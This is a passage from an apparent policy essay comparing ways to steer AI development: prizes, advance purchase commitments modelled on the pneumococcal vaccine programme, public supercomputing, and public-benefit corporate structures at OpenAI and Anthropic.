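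### Prizes

A prize pays for success and lets competitors decide how to achieve it, which avoids some of the trouble governments have in choosing which companies or technologies to back. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, but none got further than about seven miles. A year later, five finished a similar course, and a team from Stanford University won $2 million. Several of the people involved later helped build the self-driving car industry.

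The prize worked partly because everyone could see whether a vehicle had reached the end. Netflix had more trouble with a numerical target. It offered $1 million for improving its predictions of customers' film ratings by 10%, and a team won in 2009, but Netflix never put the full winning system into use because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. A prize for AI that comforts patients or explains a diagnosis would also need a scoring rule, so it could end up rewarding high scores on another benchmark.

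### Promises to buy

In an advance purchase commitment, donors promise to subsidize a product before it is on sale, and pay only if someone supplies it and people want it. The best-tested example is for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion. Manufacturers received about $7 for each early dose. In return, they agreed to supply poor countries for ten years, charging no more than $3.50 a dose once the subsidy ran out.

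By 2020, three vaccines were available under the programme and more than 150 million children had received one, according to a review by the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. They cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. Two of the vaccines were already close to completion when donors made the commitment, so the commitment probably did more to get factories built than to start research. Poor countries might eventually have received the vaccines without it. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, arrived a decade after the commitment and was cheaper, which is some evidence that a guaranteed market can attract new developers.

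Much of this doesn't transfer to general-purpose AI. Regulators already knew how to test a vaccine, doses were much alike, and the product didn't change every few months. If donors promised to pay for each useful conversation with a chatbot, developers would have a reason to produce conversations that only looked useful. Production also isn't the main obstacle for AI, because a company can copy a finished model almost for free.

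The method suits products such as Panetta's robotic pets much better. Panetta thinks most of the technology already exists, as it did for the first two vaccines. A health service could promise a subsidy of $1,000 each for the first 50,000 robots that reduce distress among people with dementia in an independent trial, provided the maker then keeps the price below $500. The subsidy would cost $50 million if the robots worked and almost nothing if they didn't. The trial would also have to test safety, since Panetta worries about the harm an AI that makes things up could do in the home of someone who can't tell that something has gone wrong.

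### Public computing

Governments can also provide computers and let researchers choose the projects. The Swiss researchers trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 specialized chips, and an American pilot programme has given academics access to computing power since 2024. This allows some research that no customer would pay for. Giving academics more computing power could also help explain why company researchers study a narrower range of topics than academics do. If academics with equally powerful computers also narrowed their range, equipment would be a better explanation than profit.

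Scale is the main thing that doesn't transfer. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen, and few governments would match that for research without a clear purpose. Chesterman and Loy conclude that universities should concentrate on checking and explaining research rather than try to compete with companies for the most advanced models. That makes sense for most universities, but it would leave companies to decide what the most advanced models are for.

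### Companies with a public purpose

The last approach is to leave AI development in companies but give control of them to someone other than ordinary shareholders. OpenAI has tried this the longest. In November 2023 the board of its non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board reinstated him within five days. The non-profit had full legal control, but the company couldn't operate without its staff or its investors' money.

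Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

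Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue directors who fail to keep this balance, so the wider public cannot enforce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Many of them own shares, so they would have a personal interest in the outcome of a dispute over money.

It is also hard to tell whether the structure has changed what Anthropic builds. Its coding tools are useful, but an ordinary company would also have chosen to build them for profit. Its refusal to sell advertising is more informative, but the company gives up little revenue by it. Better evidence would be a large, profitable product that the trust had stopped, or an unprofitable one that the trust had insisted on.
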